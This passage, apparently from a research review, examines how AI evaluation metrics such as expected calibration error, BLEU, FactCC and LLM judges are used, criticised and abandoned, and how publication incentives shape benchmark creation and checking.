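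Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but leave fewer answers in each, so chance matters more. A perfectly calibrated model that states 0.70 on ten answers will get seven right on average, but it will often get six or eight. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling. The expected gap is about 0.11 with ten answers and 0.01 with a thousand. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, the same model therefore tends to get a lower ECE on a larger test set. A model tested on 200 questions could look worse calibrated than an equally well-calibrated competitor tested on 20,000.

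Nixon et al. (2019), Kumar et al. (2019) and Roelofs et al. (2022) all criticised the way researchers estimate expected calibration error (ECE). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) cites all three for the finding that the number and type of bins can change which method ranks first.

### The proposed replacements

Researchers have proposed several ways round these problems:

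- Adaptive calibration error, from Nixon and colleagues, moves the boundaries so that the bins follow the data. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) explains that the aim is to give more weight to the levels of confidence that a model uses most. This suits models that mostly use the top of the scale, like the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, because most of their answers would share one of ten equal bins.
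- Smooth calibration error has no bins. Each answer contributes to the estimate at nearby levels of confidence, and its influence fades with distance, so moving an answer from 0.699 to 0.701 makes almost no difference.
- Rank-calibration error checks whether a model's worse outputs come with more uncertainty. It can use graded quality instead of right-or-wrong marks.
- Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, give a forecaster the best expected result for stating the true probability. Another is negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises a model for giving the correct answer a very low probability.

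The adaptive and smooth versions improve the estimate of calibration error, but they measure only calibration, so, like ECE, they don't detect the problem with Model A. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) demonstrated this on a popular image classifier in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They measured the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence for each of 40,000 other images. They compared this method with temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes a network's probabilities more or less extreme. The scores below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

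| Correction | ECE | Adaptive | Smooth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.42 | 9.44 | 9.44 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.59 | 5.46 | 2.60 | 21.95 |
| Same confidence for every image | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 27.51 |

The constant had by far the lowest score on all three calibration errors but the worst Brier score. Accuracy couldn't reveal the problem because the classifier's answers hadn't changed. A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE could have presented the constant as a major advance.

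Chidambaram and Ge found that many papers report little besides expected calibration error (ECE). They name several influential ones, each with at least 100 citations, that give only accuracy and ECE or close variants of it. Two of these, from 2020, were among the first studies of calibration in language models. Chidambaram and Ge want new work to report a proper scoring rule as well, but they don't dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

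### How often researchers use them

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers use each replacement. The closest evidence is from a survey of 159 papers on measuring uncertainty in language models, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026). Of the 146 papers that tested whether uncertainty predicts correctness, 81 (55 per cent) reported only ranking metrics such as AUROC. Calibration metrics were the second most common family, but the survey counts ECE together with its adaptive and maximum-error variants.

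The survey's tables give more detail on 69 methods that read a model's internal states, listing a calibration metric for ten of them and a proper scoring rule for two. Some of the methods produce distances or other raw scores that aren't probabilities, so ECE would not apply to them directly. Even so, ECE dominates calibration research but not uncertainty research as a whole, where studies more often report a ranking score without a calibration score than the reverse.

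Papers that measure calibration tend to add newer scores without dropping ECE. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses the Brier score as its main measure and reports ECE and AUROC as supplements. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports ECE and the Brier score in its main experiments and uses other binned and smooth estimates as extra checks. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports ECE, adaptive error, the Brier score and AUROC together. *h-calibration* (2025) lists at least ten measures of calibration error for a classifier's top answer alone. These examples are not a representative sample, but each still includes ECE alongside measures meant to replace it.

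### The same answer in a different prompt

For language models, how a tester obtains the confidence can matter much more than the formula for calibration error. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared stated confidence with token confidence, which comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. These probabilities depend on the text before the answer.

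Kim and Kang asked five open models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong mark fixed, and measured the answer's token confidence in different contexts, including the original prompt and just the question followed by "Answer:". With four datasets, this gave 20 combinations of model and data. The table shows the averages for token confidence.

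| Token confidence | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The average expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, although the models went from mostly underconfident to overconfident and their confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. ECE measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so confidence that is 0.3 too low scores the same as confidence that is 0.3 too high.

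The ECE changed a lot within individual combinations. After the bare question, the ECEs of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average, and changing the context shifted that difference by an average of 0.287. This clearly reversed which source had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations, and there were also eight clear reversals in AUROC. Two teams using different contexts could therefore test the same model on the same answers and recommend opposite sources of confidence.

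The bare question is an extreme comparison. When Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short answer, switching from that prompt to the original one changed the ECE difference by just 0.113, with no clear reversals. The effect also mostly disappeared on multiple-choice questions. It appeared in larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the study did not test commercial models or models that reason before they answer.

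In the same experiment, the faults criticized in 2019 had less effect than the rule for grading answers could have. Switching from ten-bin ECE to other estimates, including a smooth one, changed the difference between the two sources by at most 0.027. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contained it, changed the difference by 0.181 when the prompt was the bare question. Each combination had between 734 and 1,155 questions, so bins could matter more in a smaller test. Still, failing to report the prompt is probably a bigger problem than using ECE instead of a smooth version.

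Stated confidence also had weaknesses. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' confidence was on average only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. In 68 per cent of pairs, the correct answer got the same confidence or less. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in the dataset's standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between correct and wrong answers.

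### Long answers and faulty marking

Researchers usually report a ranking score alongside ECE, but both depend on the same labels marking each answer right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that errors in these labels can favour some confidence methods over others.

Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and a model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One common method computes confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the answer. If each word has a probability of 0.9, the one-word answer gets a confidence of 0.90 and the six-word answer gets 0.53. Many studies mark answers with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap, and count anything below 0.5 as wrong. The longer answer scores only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. The answer is correct,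 and both its scores are low only because it is long. But because it is marked wrong, the method gets credit for giving it lower confidence.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods on four models and four datasets, using seven ways to judge whether an answer was correct. The ranking of the methods depended on which way they used. A baseline that used only answer length was competitive with the other methods when correctness was judged by word overlap, but came last when it was judged by LLMs. The LLM judges also agreed most closely with people, who had checked 450 of the answers.

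Marking errors are harmful when they share a bias with the confidence method. Random errors would have done less harm, since Santilli and colleagues prove that they make AUROC noisier and pull it towards 0.5 without favouring any method. An LLM judge could introduce a new shared bias if the same model also supplies the confidence. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human marks before using it on a new task.

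### Confidence during a long task

Pooled scores are riskier for agents, because an agent may take dozens of steps and its confidence can be wrong in different ways at different stages. Lin and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 300 questions by searching for articles, with a limit of six steps. At every step, the model estimated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The ECE pooled over all steps was 0.125.

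Lin and colleagues then calculated the signed gap at each step. At the first step, the model's estimates were on average 0.166 below its actual success rate. The gap rose at every step, and by the sixth the estimates were 0.320 too high. Only 15 runs got that far, but estimates for the later steps combined were also clearly too high, by 0.286. A standard recalibration reduced the pooled ECE to just 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Someone using the recalibrated estimates to decide when to stop a struggling agent would still be misled in the later steps, where the decision matters most.

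Calculating ECE separately for each step would not have shown clearly whether calibration was worse at some steps than others. The worst step with enough data had 2.3 times the pooled ECE. But when Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated agent with the same number of runs, its worst step typically had 2.2 times the pooled value, purely because small groups inflate the score. Keeping the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy revealed a pattern that was not visible in the usual absolute values.

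Gemini 3.1 Pro also drifted. It was overconfident at every step, and more so towards the end. On the same questions, it succeeded more often than the Qwen model (71.7 per cent against 65.7) but had a worse pooled ECE (0.248).

A small Llama model produced a real example of Model A in a simulated household with a 50-step limit. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. Recalibration lowered the ECE to below 0.001, the best of the four forecasts compared, by making the estimates nearly identical, which left the AUROC at 0.498. A forecast based only on how many steps the agent had taken had a slightly higher ECE, 0.009, but an AUROC of 0.768.

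Good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee a good forecast for the whole task either. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent with two steps that each succeed half the time. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the task. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the true figure is 0.5. If one succeeds only when the other fails, it is 0. For two steps, the exact relation is

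P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the steps' success rates and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. In the household tasks, errors tended to occur in the same runs. Multiplying the success rates of a Qwen model's first 20 steps predicted that 49 per cent of runs would get through them without a mistake, but 62 per cent did.

### Convenience or inertia

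Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, suggests that expected calibration error (ECE) may still be used because it is easy, intuitive and good enough for most purposes. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that ECE depends on the number of bins and can be deceptively low, but reports it because it is easy to interpret and a standard baseline. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) lists more faults, including that constant predictions can score well, and also reports ECE.

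Interpretability is a good reason to keep using ECE. It measures whether "80 per cent sure" means right 80 per cent of the time, which people want to know. AUROC doesn't measure this. A model that states 0.99 on every correct answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but a clinic that acts on anything above 0.95 would act on all the mistakes. The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, and a value of 0.16 is hard to interpret. The 81 papers that reported only ranking metrics therefore left out important information about calibration too.

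ECE is simple, which is a reason to report it but not to report it alone. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all need the same two inputs, a confidence and a correctness mark for each answer. Anyone who has calculated one can calculate the others in a few lines of code. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports ECE and AUROC for 80 models, so reporting both is practical on a large scale.

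Comparability with earlier work is the weakest defence. Two published ECE values are comparable only if the papers used similar bins, test sets of similar size and difficulty, the same rule for marking answers and, for token confidence, the same prompt. Kim and Kang's results suggest that using a different marking rule or prompt can change ECE by as much as the effects researchers are trying to measure. Without comparability, this defence rests mostly on familiarity. Familiarity also helps to keep the translation score BLEU in use, and reviewers may reinforce it by asking for numbers they know.

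Papers that report only ECE and accuracy can therefore fairly be criticized for using ECE out of inertia, since assigning the same confidence to every answer could beat their methods on ECE without readers noticing. This criticism is much less fair to papers that also report a ranking score or a proper scoring rule and describe how they obtained the confidence.

ECE is harder to defend for long answers. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, conclude from a systematic review that existing metrics miss much of the meaning of longer text. ECE needs each answer to be marked right or wrong, but a two-page medical summary may contain thirty correct statements and one dangerous error. The usual Brier score and AUROC need the same kind of mark. Rank-calibration error can use a graded mark, but it doesn't measure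 whether answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time.

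## Citation, use and disuse

Researchers have kept using expected calibration error long after critics documented its faults, but many other metrics are never used by anyone except their creators. The clearest count of such metrics comes from machine translation, which is only a comparison case because its metrics score quality rather than trustworthiness. The standard translation metric is BLEU, introduced in 2002, which measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human translation of the same text.

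*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) covers 769 papers that compared translation systems at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8 per cent of them. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU. About 96 of these (89 per cent) never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, apart from the papers that proposed them. Only chrF and RIBES appeared in more than two papers.

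Reliance on BLEU even grew. Over the whole period, 74.3 per cent of the papers used BLEU with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 the share was 82.1 per cent.

These metrics went unused even though their creators had shown that they agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. The choice of metric could also change which system came out ahead. In a 2020 translation competition, one Japanese-to-English system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, which most papers would treat as a clear improvement. Human judges ranked the other system higher, and it also scored higher on chrF, though that difference was not statistically significant.

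Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stay with BLEU because it lets them compare their results with earlier papers, or because differences in BLEU feel easier to interpret than differences in a less familiar score. But BLEU scores from different papers may not be comparable, because they depend on how the text was processed. When Marie and colleagues scored the same Japanese-to-English translations after different routine steps, such as removing capital letters or separating punctuation from words, BLEU ranged from 25.5 to 27.8, a spread about twice the 1.1-point lead in the competition. Yet in 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 per cent of papers compared their own scores with scores copied from other papers.

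### Translation after 2020

A count that stops in 2020 gives the newest metrics no time to find users. COMET, a neural network that learns from human ratings of translations, appeared at one of the same conferences that year, so Marie and colleagues would probably have counted it as unused. A recount in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) found COMET in 36 of 345 recent translation papers, or 10.4 per cent. BLEU was in 341 of them, which is 98.8 per cent again. (One of the search terms was "BLEU", which may have raised its share slightly.)

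Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, tracked the change over a longer period. They used three openly available language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and a fourth model to check the records. Their main analysis covers 3,334 papers on generating text. Among those on translation, the share using BLEU fell from 88.6 per cent in 2020 to 61.8 per cent in 2025, while the share using COMET reached 39.0 per cent.

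The two sets of BLEU figures are not directly comparable because Marie and colleagues chose papers that compared systems and had "translation" or "MT" in the title, whereas Yang and colleagues included any paper that their models classified as working on translation. The fall within the second study is still large. BLEU remains the most common translation metric, but its dominance seems to be declining about two decades after it appeared.

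Researchers usually add newer metrics to the old ones instead of replacing them, and they seldom explain what the old ones are for, a pattern Yang and colleagues call "metric inertia". Two annotators checked 183 mentions of metrics in 50 randomly chosen papers, and both found a statement of which quality the metric measured in only 21 per cent of cases. For BLEU, they found one about 12 per cent of the time, and the stated quality differed from paper to paper. In *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) examined more than 3,500 published results across language processing and concluded that most of the metrics in use had properties that could make them poor measures of a model's performance.

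### Why translation may differ

The 89 per cent figure should not be applied directly to trustworthiness metrics. Of the 108 translation metrics, 79 came from an annual metrics competition run alongside the translation competition, and some entrants may never have expected anyone else to use their metrics. Faithfulness metrics mostly come from ordinary papers, whose authors have more reason to want users.

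The translation metrics also all serve the same purpose, for which BLEU was already the established metric. Expected calibration error is similarly established for calibration, but faithfulness of explanations has no such standard metric, so people may adopt a new faithfulness metric more easily. But many faithfulness metrics need access to a model's internals or a lot of computing power, which limits who can run them. It is not clear which effect is larger.

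Translation researchers also have better evidence about their metrics, because the annual competitions supply large sets of human ratings that anyone can use to test new metrics. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, point out that most other kinds of text generation have nothing comparable. An unused faithfulness metric may therefore never have been tested for validity, whereas unused translation metrics have often passed some test.

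### The rise and decline of FactCC

FactCC, the factual-consistency scorer that Kryściński and colleagues introduced in 2019, gained users and then became less popular. It measures factual faithfulness, so it is also a comparison case.

Its creators trained it on sentences altered by a program. To make inconsistent examples, the program negated a sentence or swapped a name, pronoun or number. It could change "The company hired 300 people" to "The company hired 40 people", taking the 40 from elsewhere in the article. To make consistent examples, it translated a sentence into another language and back, which changed the wording but usually kept the meaning. On real summaries, the best version had a weighted accuracy of 72.88 per cent, about 20 points above an earlier kind of model, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022).

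Other researchers began using FactCC within months. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) used a rebuilt and retrained copy to evaluate a new summarisation system. By October 2020, *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020) had used FactCC alongside a second scorer, which checks whether questions about the summary have the same answers in the source. The paper added this scorer because Wang and colleagues had found that the question-based approach agreed better with human judgements than FactCC did.

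*Falsesum* (2022) summarises two of the later studies that criticised FactCC. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that FactCC did well only on easy tests, in which the consistent summaries mostly copied the source and the inconsistent ones mostly reworded it. A scorer could pass such a test by detecting copying. Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that the artificial errors in FactCC's training data poorly matched the errors that summarisers make when they reword a lot.

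*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) then tested FactCC on six datasets of summaries that people had checked. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50 per cent. FactCC scored 75.9 per cent on the dataset from its own paper but averaged 62.8 per cent over all six, which implies an average of about 60 per cent on the other five. The scorer that the paper introduced, also called SummaC, averaged 74.4 per cent.

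SummaC uses models trained for textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier attempts had given such a model the whole document at once, and it coped badly because it had learned from single sentences. SummaC instead compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. In the simpler of its two versions, it keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages them. In one example, the best matches for three sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04:

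Score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

The 0.04 identifies the third sentence as unsupported. But when the model processed the whole document and summary together, it gave a 0.91 probability that the summary was supported.

### What replaced it

In the first version of their study, *Order in the Evaluation Court*, Yang and colleagues reported that FactCC was common in summarisation papers from 2021 to 2023 and "then dropped out". Their chart showed only the ten most frequent metrics in each year, so a metric could drop off it while still in use. The later, retitled version describes an increase in 2021 and 2022 and "a recent drop", and FactCC still has the closest association with summarisation of any metric on the chart. The study shows that FactCC's use declined, but doesn't prove that people have stopped using it.

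No single metric took its place. Yang and colleagues counted 28 papers that used SummaC, 23 that used UniEval (which scores several qualities), 12 that used QAFactEval (which works by asking questions) and 7 that used MiniCheck, a newer fact-checking model. AlignScore, another consistency scorer, appeared in 14 summarisation papers. Together, these five metrics were used in at most 84 of the roughly 734 summarisation papers, or 11 per cent. LLM judges were used much more widely, with 465 papers across all kinds of text generation using one to rate something that Yang and colleagues classified as factual truth.

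Evidence of FactCC's flaws and changing fashion probably both contributed to its decline, but the dates suggest that the evidence was not enough by itself. Critics had identified the main flaws by 2021, but FactCC stayed among the leading metrics for up to two more years and lost that position at about the time LLM judges became popular. Researchers kept using BLEU through a much longer period of criticism, so published flaws don't always stop researchers from using a metric. They may need a convenient alternative as well as a reason to switch.

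The successors' better scores on older tests also did not guarantee better results on newer systems. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) tested nine factuality metrics, including some based on ChatGPT, and found that their performance varied substantially between older and newer summarisers. The types of error had also changed. *TRUE* (2022), another re-evaluation of consistency metrics, included an entailment scorer with 11 billion parameters, so some of the progress may have come from bigger models. Separating these causes would require reading the summarisation papers from those years and noting any stated reasons for the choice of metric.

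FactCC's data also remained in use after FactCC stopped being used as a metric. The more accurate version of SummaC was trained on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples to combine its sentence scores. A paper that cites FactCC may therefore be citing it for its data.

### Growing interest in faithfulness

Interest in factual faithfulness was rising when FactCC fell out of the leading group, so a loss of interest in the property can't explain FactCC's decline. Schmidtová and colleagues searched 24,291 papers on text generation, published between 1952 and 2025, for evaluation terms. Among papers that reported human evaluation, the share mentioning faithfulness as a criterion rose from 1.7 per cent in 2015 to 29.8 per cent in 2025.

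The increase is too large to be an accident of wording, but the 29.8 per cent figure probably overstates how many papers asked people to judge faithfulness. The search covered each paper's full text, so it could count a study that discussed faithfulness in its literature review but asked people to rate only fluency. Schmidtová and colleagues give a similar warning about "accuracy", which appeared in 52.8 per cent of the human-evaluation papers, mostly as a loose term for good performance.

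They attribute the rise to research on hallucination, which is when a model produces content that its source doesn't support. The rise is therefore weak evidence about interest in whether explanations reflect a model's reasoning. It also doesn't measure the use of any particular metric, since people can rate faithfulness without one.

### LLM judges and human checks

LLM judges are the clearest case of researchers adopting a method before validating it for most of its uses. In Yang and colleagues' study, under 1 per cent of papers used LLM judges before 2023 and 46 per cent did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2025.

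The two large surveys give different figures for how often researchers check these judges, mostly because they use different denominators. Yang and colleagues report explicit comparisons with people in fewer than 8 per cent of all 3,334 papers, but 2,655 of those papers had no LLM judge to check. Schmidtová and colleagues report that 61.4 per cent of papers with an LLM judge also include human evaluation.

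The table shows both studies' figures as shares of the papers that used a judge.

| Among papers with an LLM judge | Yang and colleagues | Schmidtová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Also report human evaluation | 433 of 679 (64%) | 61.4% |
| Compare or check the judge | 254 of 679 (37.4%) | about 53% |

The studies nearly agree on how often papers report any human evaluation. The 53 per cent in the second row is 61.4 per cent multiplied by 86.2 per cent, the share of those papers that mentioned validation or manual checking. Mentioning either is a looser standard than reporting an explicit comparison. A paper could meet it by saying that its authors looked over some of the judge's output, even if they never measured how often they agreed with it.

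Schmidtová and colleagues found only 352 papers with an LLM judge, so their figure would be about 0.8 per cent if it were also a share of all the papers in their collection. The 8 per cent is therefore correct but a poor measure of how careful users of LLM judges are. Probably between a third and a half of them check their judges.

Even that range is uncertain. Two people who read the same 90 papers to decide whether each had compared its judge with human ratings agreed on 75.6 per cent of them (0.45 after correcting for chance). The studies also differ on how common LLM judges are. Yang and colleagues found them in 46 per cent of papers, while Schmidtová and colleagues found them in 224 papers from 2025, roughly 14 per cent of that year's total based on their other figures. The second group searched for set phrases, such as a model's name followed by "evaluates", and describe their counts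 as a lower bound. Translation papers, which seldom use LLM judges, also make up more than half of their collection but only a quarter of Yang and colleagues'.

Skipping the check may have been reasonable for some papers. If earlier work has tested the same judge with the same prompt on the same kind of text, repeating the test adds little. But this doesn't justify skipping the check when a study had already collected the human ratings it needed. Of the 179 papers that used both a judge and human raters without comparing them, 76.3 per cent (about 137) had both score at least one of the same qualities, and so could have reported a comparison.

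A comparison with human ratings can also show that an LLM judge is unreliable. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues' annotators read closely, LLM judges agreed moderately well with people about overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the correlations varied widely, with medians around 0.4 or lower. These results are weak grounds for calling the judges validated. For the faithfulness of explanations, even perfect agreement would prove little, because human raters can't judge it.

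After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. LLM judges have therefore not simply replaced people, but validation of the judges did not seem to be catching up with their use. In 2025, 16 per cent of all papers compared an LLM judge with people. That was about 35 per cent of the papers that used a judge, slightly below the average for the whole period.

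### Stale repositories

Benchmark creators usually publish their data and code online, so these files provide another kind of evidence. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 137 (70 per cent) had a "stale" repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 96 (49 per cent) had a stale dataset on Hugging Face. The paper doesn't define "stale", but the word normally means nobody has updated the files for some time.

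A stale repository is weak evidence that people have abandoned a benchmark. Test questions are supposed to stay the same, because changing them would make new scores incomparable with old ones. A benchmark that was finished in 2023 and not updated since may have nothing wrong with it, and people can still download and run it. They may also be running a copy that somebody else maintains. Releases of new safety benchmarks peaked in 2023, at 57, so much of the catalogue has had three years to become inactive.

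Lack of maintenance matters more when something needs fixing. Without active maintainers, the error in FaithCoT-Bench's documentation would still be there. Code can also stop working when the software it relies on changes. The date of a repository's last update therefore helps in judging how much trouble a new user might have, but finding out whether people have stopped using a benchmark requires records of who ran it and when.

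Solanke also places seven of the 195 benchmarks in a "Popular" tier, which is for benchmarks of any complexity that have become community standards or attracted many citations. The other three tiers (high, medium and low) describe complexity, so seven is not a count of the benchmarks with many users.

When a paper makes several contributions, its citation count can't show how many people used any one of them. The paper that introduced AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether jailbreaks work, has more than 2,600 citations, but it also introduced a well-known attack method, and many of the citations may be for that.

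Reports from AI companies are better evidence of use, since a published score means someone ran the test. BBQ, for instance, has continued to appear in these reports despite doubts about what its accuracy score measures. But companies choose which results to publish, and a test may be missing for any of several reasons. Outsiders know why Anthropic dropped the hint test only because the company explained it. A published score also doesn't show that the company based any decision on it.

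### What benchmark developers know about use

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Four worked in industry and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity.

The participants were often unsure whether anyone was using their benchmarks, or for what. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used." Two participants had tailored or tested benchmarks with real clients, so they knew of some use, but couldn't tell whether the wider field had adopted those benchmarks.

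Participants in industry used internal tests for their own safety evaluations rather than relying on published benchmarks. These tests drew on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback. One participant thought that companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. Another worried that the benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

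We can't tell how common any of this is from five people recruited through professional networks and social media. But if other companies work the same way, published records could be misleading. A benchmark might appear in every major company's reports but have little effect on what the companies release. Another might look unused because the only people running it work at a company that never mentions it.

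Li and colleagues also note that benchmarks have no equivalent of the deprecation notices that warn programmers when software is out of date. Researchers can keep citing a benchmark and reusing its data after the conditions under which it was validated have changed, and its creators may not know that anyone still needs a warning.

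## Publication incentives

Many of the patterns so far, from the unused translation metrics to the long lives of BLEU and expected calibration error, have a popular explanation, which is that the research system rewards the wrong work. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can publish a new metric or benchmark and get credit for it.
2. Checking somebody else's metric brings less credit.
3. Reviewers expect familiar scores, so leaving one out is risky.
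4. Researchers therefore propose many metrics, check few of them and keep using the old ones.

Any of the first three claims could be false, and even if all three are true, they may not be the main cause. Faithfulness metrics have no known correct answers to compare against, so checking one would be difficult no matter how much credit researchers got for doing it.

### The reward for a new benchmark

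NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because such work often didn't fit among papers on algorithms. The track gives researchers a prestigious place to publish new benchmarks. It received 987 submissions in 2023 and 1,820 in 2024, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), and accepted 25.3 per cent of the 2024 submissions, or about 460 papers. These figures include datasets as well as benchmarks, and the whole conference was growing, so the track may not have caused the increase.

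A new benchmark also seems to earn a normal amount of credit. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) with 382 other papers on the same subjects. All of them appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, which was citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. The comparison papers came from curated reading lists and were probably better known than average, so benchmarks may do better against ordinary papers than this result suggests.

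### Working code and well-known authors

This credit could still encourage careful work if researchers cited better benchmarks more. Chu and colleagues examined one kind of quality, the code. Two researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, allowing up to four hours for setup and repairs, and the study kept the better result. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

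- 12 benchmarks (39 per cent) ran without changes.
- 9 ran after the testers fixed something. The commonest problems were mismatched software versions and file paths that didn't exist.
- 3 did not run.
- 7 had no code to run, because the authors had released only data or had no accessible repository.

The 39 per cent is a share of all 31 papers, although Chu and colleagues call it a share of repositories. Half of the 24 benchmarks with code to run worked as supplied. If two teams repair a broken benchmark in different ways, their scores may not be comparable.

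Benchmarks whose code ran unchanged had a significantly higher citation density than those without accessible code, while benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not. However, a direct comparison between code that ran unchanged and code that needed repairs was inconclusive. Measures of coding standards, such as the score from Pylint (a program that flags errors and untidy style), had no significant correlation with citation density. With only 27 repositories, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

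Author prominence was much more clearly associated with citation density. The highest h-index among a paper's authors correlated with it at 0.71. A researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. Chu and colleagues stress that this correlation is not evidence of causation. Prominent researchers may get more attention for the same work, or they may do better work. The association with working code could also run in either direction, since a popular benchmark gives its authors a reason to keep the code working.

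Citations are only a proxy for adoption here, because no central record shows who runs a benchmark. Another proxy is how quickly a repository gains GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. This rate correlated at only 0.47 with citation density, so the two measures often rank the popularity of benchmarks differently. Citations, stars and code quality don't measure validity.

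### Less credit for checking

The evidence that researchers get less credit for checking published work than for producing new work is mostly testimony. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) has invited researchers to repeat published work since 2018. In 2023 its organisers listed low incentives to publish such work among their problems. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, they acknowledge that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward studies with no new architecture, record score or dataset.

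Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) collected examples in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned version of the standard one, but described the error only on Twitter, saying the field wouldn't value a paper about it. In another case, a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) got 2 per cent as many citations as the original.

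Almost any paper would have few citations compared with a famous one, so the 2 per cent figure is less damning than it sounds. At that rate, a critique of a paper with 2,000 citations would have 40. A fairer test would compare critiques with ordinary new papers from the same year by similar authors, but nobody seems to have run it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce.

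There is firmer evidence that researchers notice problems in datasets without updating the documentation. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, analysed 66 papers on text generation. More than 28 per cent pointed out problems in datasets, but only one contributed to a dataset's documentation, so later users would have to find the same problems again.

Researchers publish checks of existing metrics, often together with something new. Laban and colleagues tested FactCC while introducing a rival metric, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a new benchmark, and Bentham and colleagues' certified replication proposed a corrected score. Adding something new probably makes a check easier to publish, but researchers introducing a rival metric also benefit if the old one does badly. A plain replication by a team with no metric of its own would be more impartial, but it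 probably earns the least credit.

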